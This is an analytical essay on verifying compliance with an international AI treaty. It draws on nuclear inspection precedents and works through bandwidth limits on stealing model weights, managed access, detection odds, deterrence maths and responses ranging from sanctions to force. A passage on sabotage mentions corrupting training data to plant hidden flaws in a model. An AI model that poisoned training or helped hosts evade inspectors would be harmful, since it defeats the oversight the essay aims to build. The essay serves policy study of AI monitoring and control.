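1. The host secretly exposes two sets of detectors in advance, so that they already contain the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead blocks many neutrons, the detectors start with many bubbles.
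2. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the suspect item.
3. The neutron beam passes through each item and adds its image to the negative.
4. The two sides count the bubbles. If the items are the same, every detector shows about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

Suppose a detector would record 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it, but only 400 behind the thickest part of the warhead, which blocks most of the neutrons. The host preloads the detector behind that part with 800 bubbles, bringing its total to 1,200. A detector behind a thinner part might start with 300 and gain 900. The inspector sees 1,200 in both cases and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the host has removed some material, more neutrons get through and the total exceeds 1,200.

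The random choice in the second step stops the host from preparing a negative that matches a fake, because the inspector might use that negative on the genuine warhead, where it wouldn't fit. With two items, a cheating host has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round and a 97 percent chance of being caught within five rounds (1 − 0.5^5), though Glaser (2015) gives 95 percent. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors.

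Glaser, Barak and Goldston based their 2014 result on calculations. Philippe and colleagues then tested the method with real neutrons, using a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. They hid the pattern under a hood and placed seven detectors behind it. They tested one identical pattern and four altered ones, and repeated each measurement ten times. The method confirmed the identical pattern and could distinguish patterns that differed significantly.

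Small differences remain hard to see. Random variation in a count of about 1,200 bubbles is around 35, or 3 percent, so a smaller change in one detector would disappear in the noise unless the inspectors took more measurements. Philippe and colleagues also calculate that if inspectors examine ten items in one round, and the test itself misses a fake 10 percent of the time, a cheating host can still escape 19 percent of the time:

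1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.19

Repeating the test lowers the chance that a fake warhead will pass. The extra rounds are needed because the test keeps the warhead's details private. Before testing, the inspectorate also has to obtain a reference warhead it trusts, perhaps from a missile it picked itself.

Comparing two AI models is easier than comparing two warheads, because inspectors can use hashes instead of neutrons. If the hash of the model on a company's servers matches the hash of the model that evaluators tested, the two are identical, and the inspector doesn't have to see the weights. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so hashes can't show that two models are nearly the same, which Harack and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Like the warhead test, the comparison shows only that two things match, so someone still has to establish that the model that evaluators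 tested complied with the rules.

Similar methods could protect the locations of sensitive sites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a way to track warheads under a treaty without revealing sensitive operational data. A host could register the chips at its military sites in much the same way.

### What a transmission limit protects

A host can also limit how fast data leaves a room where inspectors or their devices work. Assume a limit of 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second. A model with one terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief who used the entire connection would need about 250 years:

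8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 billion seconds

A training method is much smaller. A clear description might take up 10 kilobytes, or about 1,700 words, which leaves in 80 seconds:

80,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 80 seconds

| Secret | Assumed size | Time to send at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| Add-on that adapts a model to a new task | 100 megabytes | 9 days |
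| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
| One user's conversation | 5 kilobytes | 40 seconds |
| Password or cryptographic key | 32 bytes | A quarter of a second |

The limit therefore protects weights but not ideas. Even if a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them would take more than 60 years. A key like the one METR's attacker stole would take almost no time to send, though the host can change its keys after every visit.

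A much lower limit would protect ideas better. An inspectorate that receives only 3,000 yes-or-no verdicts a year gets 3,000 bits, so a device rigged to hide a training method in its verdicts would need 27 years to send it. Baker and colleagues add that the host can often predict what the verdicts should be and look for anything unexpected in them. But inspectors who receive so little information can't investigate a failure.

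Limits on cables don't restrict what an inspector can remember. An inspector can read 1,700 words in seven minutes and write down the main points that evening. Secrecy agreements and restrictions on later jobs discourage this but can't prevent it. Baker and colleagues mention a drastic option, physically isolating human auditors who volunteer for it. They also consider using AI auditors, whose memory an operator can wipe after the inspection, though in 2025 they didn't know when such systems would be reliable enough. The surest way to protect a training method is to leave it out of the inspection, which is possible when the rule concerns the number of chips but not when it concerns how the host trains its models.

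### The cost of stopping the chips

Some hosts may prefer to stop work during a visit, so that there is less to see. Inspectors may want this too, since nobody can move a running job or swap a server unnoticed in a silent hall. Assume that a chip earns 2 dollars an hour. A 24-hour halt at the 50,000-chip site then costs:

50,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $2.4 million

This is about 0.3 percent of the $876 million the site would earn in a year. Four such halts a year would cost $9.6 million. Four such halts a year at each of the 200 sites in the earlier staffing example would cost hosts $1.9 billion, about 50 times the $37 million the inspectorate would pay its inspectors.

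The real loss could be higher or lower. An idle site saves electricity, but an interrupted training run may lose the work done since its last checkpoint, and customers may not come back. The loss is also larger when chips are scarce, because they earn more then.

Inspectors can avoid most of this cost by closing one hall at a time. Stopping 2,500 chips for a day costs $120,000. But the host could then move hidden work to another hall, so somebody has to watch the connections between halls. And if all 50,000 chips are training one model, stopping a few thousand may stop the rest. It would be sensible to schedule full halts for times when the host stops work anyway, such as during maintenance, and limit unannounced visits to checks that don't interrupt the chips.

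### Users' privacy

The people whose conversations pass through a data centre haven't agreed to an inspection, and most will never know about it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Asking hundreds of millions of users for consent would be impractical, so legislators would have to make the inspection a legal duty or a public task and define its limits. The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, so an inspector who can check a workload with a program shouldn't read the conversations.

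Privacy laws can also limit what a company may share with foreign inspectors. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and a company can't normally treat a foreign authority's order as binding unless an international agreement supports it. Chinese law forbids companies to hand personal information stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. A treaty could settle both points in advance, but a private evaluator would have no treaty to rely on, only its contract with the company.

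Random sampling exposes few users. If a site answers 100 million requests a day and a verification program rechecks 3,000 of them, each request has a 0.003 percent chance of being selected. If the check takes place inside the host's building and only a verdict comes out, nobody outside the company reads the sampled requests.

The larger risk comes from storage. The host has to keep every request, including those that users have deleted, so that inspectors can choose some at random weeks or months later. This conflicts with users' right under the GDPR to have their data erased, unless the law makes an exception. Hackers could also steal this huge archive, and the host's own government might use it for purposes unrelated to AI. A treaty could reduce these risks by setting a short storage period, requiring encryption and banning any use of the archive other than inspection.

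Even the hashes that the inspectorate keeps can reveal what a message said. Someone who guesses that a message was "yes" can hash that word and check whether the result matches the stored hash. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it and disclosing the number only if inspectors select that message.

Inspections can also intrude on the privacy of staff. Inspectors may need to confirm who works at a site, but a name, a photograph and a job title are enough for most purposes, and monitoring employees' behaviour would collect far more personal information than that.

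### Managed access, and hosts that misuse secrecy

Every protection described so far could also help a host hide a violation. In 1992, IAEA laboratories found that samples from North Korea's nuclear plant at Yongbyon didn't match the country's declaration. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two places nearby where it suspected North Korea kept nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI company or government could just as easily say, perhaps truthfully, that a locked hall contains trade secrets, users' data or classified work.

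The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see if it answers their question in some other way. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose some of the rooms at random instead of entering all of them;
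- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. The convention forbids hosts from using these rights to conceal a breach. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access and cooperation they received, so a host that hides much of the site can't expect a clean report.

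Limiting inspectors to a random sample of rooms protects a host's secrets but makes violations easier to miss. Suppose a building has 50 rooms and inspectors may enter ten, which they pick at random. The host keeps 80 percent of the rooms private. If five rooms contain forbidden equipment, the inspectors have a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 20 percent.

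An AI treaty would have to change some of these rules. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects trade secrets and leaves the chemicals in place, but at a data centre it could end the computing job that the inspectors had come to check. The host might instead have to freeze the machines and keep an encrypted copy of their contents under joint seal until the two sides agree on how to examine it.

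Managed access also works better for some questions than others. A swab can show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing the plant's other products. Inspectors can count covered racks, measure their power use and check that no cable leaves the hall without learning what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, where inspectors weighed and measured covered objects instead of looking at them directly. But if the question is what the chips are computing, the evidence inspectors need is the same information the host wants to protect. Inspectors can't answer that question by examining covered racks, so the host has to offer an information barrier or let a few people see the work.

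A host might say that a hall of 2,500 chips is running a classified military program. It might first let inspectors confirm the number of chips and disconnect the hall from the rest of the site. If the treaty limits training to 10^26 FLOP, these chips would need about 15 months to reach the limit, so regular proof that their memory has been wiped might be enough. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would need less than five days, and the inspectors would have to know much more about the program. A looser limit therefore protects secrets as well as reducing the number of inspections.

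No state has requested a challenge inspection, so inspectors have practised this form of managed access only in exercises, where the host had no real violation to hide. Hosts can have fewer disputes if they plan for inspections when they build. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A commercial data centre inside a military base would give its owner a plausible excuse to refuse almost any request.

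## Deciding on a violation and responding in time

When a host won't open a hall, or a repeated calculation doesn't match the recorded result, inspectors have an anomaly that may have an innocent explanation. Somebody has to find out whether it does, judge whether the host broke the rules and choose a response. For AI, there may be only days to do this.

### From anomaly to penalty

Acting on the first anomaly would punish many honest hosts. Suppose that 2 percent of hosts are cheating, and that a check flags 90 percent of the cheats but also 5 percent of the honest hosts. A flagged host is then guilty only about a quarter of the time:

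(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27 percent

If a second check with the same error rates also flags the host, the figure rises to 87 percent, and a third positive check raises it to 99 percent. The later checks have to use different methods, because a worn-out sensor will repeat the same wrong reading.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out who would take each step.

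| Step | Who decides | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any member can ask for it | Must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain within five days |
| Further inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Reject individual inspectors |
| Formal judgement | The Executive Council, which can call closed technical sessions | Argue its case, but the draft provides no appeal to a court |
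| Publication | No general duty to publish a finding | Expect inspectors to pass on only what concerns the treaty |
| Penalty | The council, or a single member acting alone | Complain to the council that a member misused its powers |

The American and Chinese vetoes would apply to inspections, judgements and joint penalties, but not to attacks. MIRI's draft treaty lets any member take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto the verdict on its own attack. A government that failed to get an inspection approved could therefore still claim a right to bomb the building. The treaty would be safer if inspections were easier to start than attacks.

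Daley describes a technical secretariat that the US and Chinese governments would jointly control under an agreement to declare large training runs. It would compare the records of chip use with other evidence and request access if they didn't match. The two governments would also agree in advance on the consequences of a significant breach, so they would have less to argue about in a crisis.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and logs. The article describes no joint body to judge the inspectors' findings, so each government would presumably decide for itself. Private evaluators have even less power, because they can only publish their findings, and the company can remove them.

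### When cheating pays

In 1960 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what should happen after someone detects a violation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. In its simplest form, cheating does not pay if:

p × L > G

- p is the chance of detection.
- L is the loss the cheat suffers if caught.
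- G is the gain from cheating.

If a violation is worth $1 billion to the host and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the host also thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that other governments will penalize a violation once it is detected, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion.

These figures assume that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors can stop a training run before it finishes, the cheat gains only by escaping detection, and the condition becomes:

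p × L > (1 − p) × G

With a 90 percent chance of detection and a gain of $1 billion, a penalty of about $110 million is enough to deter cheating if the cheat loses the model when caught. If the cheat can keep the model, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

A finished model is hard to take back because a copy fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, as Daley fears, the gain might exceed any penalty, and the winner might be strong enough to ignore the penalty. Nobody can reliably quantify any of this. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary of safeguards terms, though it expects the effect to grow as detection improves.

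Threatened penalties are also hard to believe if they would hurt the country imposing them. Roberts (2001) recounts that Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Iklé also thought injured countries would struggle to maintain sanctions, because they might care more about other long-term policies than about a violation that had already succeeded. The United States and China, which trade heavily with each other, have many such policies.

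### How quickly a run can finish

Suppose each chip at the 50,000-chip site can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 40 percent of that in practice. In a day, which has 86,400 seconds, the site performs:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes six days, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes 58 days. MIRI's estimate of an H100's speed is about two and a half times the one used here, which would shorten the runs to roughly two and 23 days.

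The IAEA faces a similar problem with nuclear material. In its glossary, it estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the agency's goals for detecting a diversion.

| What the cheat starts with | Time to finish | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
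| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |
| 50,000 chips, for a run of 10^25 FLOP | 6 days | None agreed |
| 50,000 chips, for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 58 days | None agreed |

Cochran finds the first estimate realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is therefore puzzled that the agency allows itself a month to notice, and he thinks even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state from building a weapon. He adds that the agency inspects less often than its own goals imply, because it lacks money and member states resist.

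At the 50,000-chip site, inspectors who came every 30 days would arrive at least once during a run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only six days, so it would have a 19 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, and no chance if the host started it as soon as the inspectors left. At a site with ten times as many chips, the 10^26 run would also take only six days.

Inspectors then need time to act. MIRI's draft sets deadlines for an explanation and for access that add up to six days, so the smaller run would be over by then even if the council voted immediately. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can take inspectors five days to enter the site.

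With a limit near 10^25 FLOP, instruments would have to monitor the chips continuously and raise an alarm within hours. Even if they record everything, an inspectorate that checks the records weeks later, as in Cankaya's design, will be too late to prevent a run, though it can prove that one took place.

Somebody would also need the authority to pause the chips while the two sides argued. A day's halt at the site costs about $2.4 million, so hosts might accept such pauses more readily if the inspectorate compensated them for false alarms.

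### North Korea's missing plutonium

In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy quickly but could not get it resolved. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and by that summer the IAEA had doubts about North Korea's declaration. North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, but the agency's laboratory results suggested it had done so several times.

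In an April 1993 briefing, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that didn't match, so there had to be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The analysis couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the agency looked for the waste. In September 1992, two officials visited a building that their hosts described as having one storey. Another party had given the agency satellite pictures taken during the building's construction, which showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed that workers had tried to conceal a second site by covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

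Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection, which the agency had never used at an undeclared site. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board, which had seen the satellite pictures in a closed session, found the country in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

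The formal stage, from request to finding, took 51 days. In that time, the 50,000-chip site could perform almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, but it did not.

In May 1994, North Korea hastily removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The IAEA recounts that its board responded by suspending all technical assistance except medical aid, and that North Korea then left the agency. A data centre's operator could destroy the equivalent evidence by deleting logs, so an inspectorate should hold its own copies, or at least hashes, before it makes an accusation.

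Bargaining achieved more than the formal procedure. In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for new power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The freeze broke down in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

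Detection therefore worked, at least for the plutonium, but the response failed, although it delayed the programme at the known plants. An eight-year delay would matter even more in AI, but a host that could expel inspectors in five days could almost complete a run of 10^25 FLOP by the time they left.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, under which inspectors had watched the gates at Votkinsk and Magna, ended with the United States and Russia accusing each other of violations. The inspections stopped in 2001, but the ban on medium-range missiles remained. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States first raised its suspicions about a new Russian cruise missile privately in 2013 and formally alleged a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty,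 including with its missile defence launchers in Europe.

The United States raised the matter more than thirty times and sent experts to six meetings, according to an American account in The Moscow Times (2019). Russia denied until 2017 that the missile existed, then said that it complied with the treaty. By March 2017, an American official had confirmed that Russia was deploying the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and that the treaty lapsed in August.

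If the American account is right, intelligence agencies detected the violation without inspectors, but the response failed. Five years of complaints didn't get the missile removed, and leaving the treaty ended the ban on it. Inspectors could have examined the disputed hardware, though a visit might not have settled how far the missile could fly.

An article in National Interest (2014) had instead recommended staying in the treaty and improving Eastern Europe's defences against cruise missiles, so that Russia would gain less from cheating. The AI equivalent might be to strengthen computer networks against whatever attacks a forbidden model made possible. This would lower the gain, G, without requiring anyone to prove the violation to the world, but a defender would first have to know what the model could do.

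### The end of New START inspections

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States later wanted to resume them, but Russia suspended its cooperation in August 2022 to protest American support for Ukraine, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

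The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assesses Russia's compliance without the inspectors' warhead counts and the twice-yearly data. The United States was still confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024, but it could not rule out a small excess for part of the year. According to the report, inspections would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it.

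New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

Russia's refusal of inspections was obvious without an inspector, so in that respect only the response failed. The United States could easily withhold data in return and considered this lawful, but it gave Russia no strong reason to let inspectors back in. The refusal then weakened detection too, because satellites couldn't replace the warhead counts. A small excess of warheads mattered little when each side had about 1,500. An inspectorate that lost access to a data centre could miss something more important, since a run of 10^25 FLOP takes only six days.

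### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under MIRI's draft, if the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the host give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come before any use of force.

Cutting off the supply of chips is the most natural sanction because so few companies make them, but it works too slowly to stop a training run that is already under way. If the 50,000-chip site replaces its chips every four years, under an embargo it would lose a quarter of them in the first year but only 4 percent in the 58 days that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes. An embargo can still punish a violator and hold back its next model.

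A remote shutdown could take effect in time, but under MIRI's draft it too would need American and Chinese consent. MIRI also mentions switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, though it leaves them out of the draft. These switches would make the threat of a penalty much more credible, but they would also let each side cripple the other's AI industry, and anyone who hacked the system could do the same.

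AI Frontiers suggests that if a country refused or expelled inspectors, its rival could sabotage important chip suppliers or the training itself. An attacker might damage the chips or corrupt the training data to plant hidden flaws in the model. Sabotage needs no vote and might slow training without starting a war. But a secretly corrupted model could be more dangerous than the one its developer intended, and damage to a shared supplier would hurt countries that had followed the rules.

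MIRI defends the right to use force because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It argues that governments would attack in an emergency whatever a treaty said, so written rules would deter violators and restrain attackers. Under the draft treaty, the attacker must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not occupy territory permanently, and other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

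The promise not to retaliate would be worth little if the target were in the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. Evidence can also be wrong, and a strike, unlike a pause, can't be reversed. Even an attack on the right building would fail if somebody had already copied the model. The register of declared sites would also serve as a list of targets, which would give a government that fears a strike a reason to leave some out.

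The threat of force is most believable against weaker countries, where it would also do the most to make the treaty look unfair. The two powers that matter most for AI each have good reason to doubt that the other would use force. Pausing the chips early is a milder response, but it does more to deter cheating because the host can expect it to happen.

A state could also withdraw openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the departing state must hand over its large clusters of chips or make them unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Longer notice helps only if inspectors can stay, since the 50,000-chip site could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

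### Penalties for companies

Domestic penalties are more credible because a government can send officials into a company's building and take the company to court. MIRI's draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for punishing forbidden research. The Act set fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosures.

Fines have to be large to matter. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the 50,000-chip site uses computing worth about $139 million:

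50,000 chips × 24 hours × 58 days × $2 = $139 million

If the company expects to gain only that much from the run and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $278 million to deter it. California's Senate Bill 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which the site earns in ten hours. Closing the site would cost the company $2.4 million a day, so a closure of about four months would be enough. A leading model is probably worth much more than the computing it needs, so the penalty would probably have to be larger. The prospect of prison might influence executives more, since they would have to serve the sentence themselves.

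A company could contest the finding in court, which protects it from a mistaken or politically motivated regulator. But a lawsuit can take years, so the law would have to let the regulator pause the disputed work in the meantime, with a quick hearing before a judge.

The government may also not want to punish the company. It might see the company as its best hope of staying ahead of a foreign rival, or worry about the cost to the company's owners, as American regulators did when they let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running. A treaty would therefore have to hold the state responsible for violations it knew about and left unpunished.
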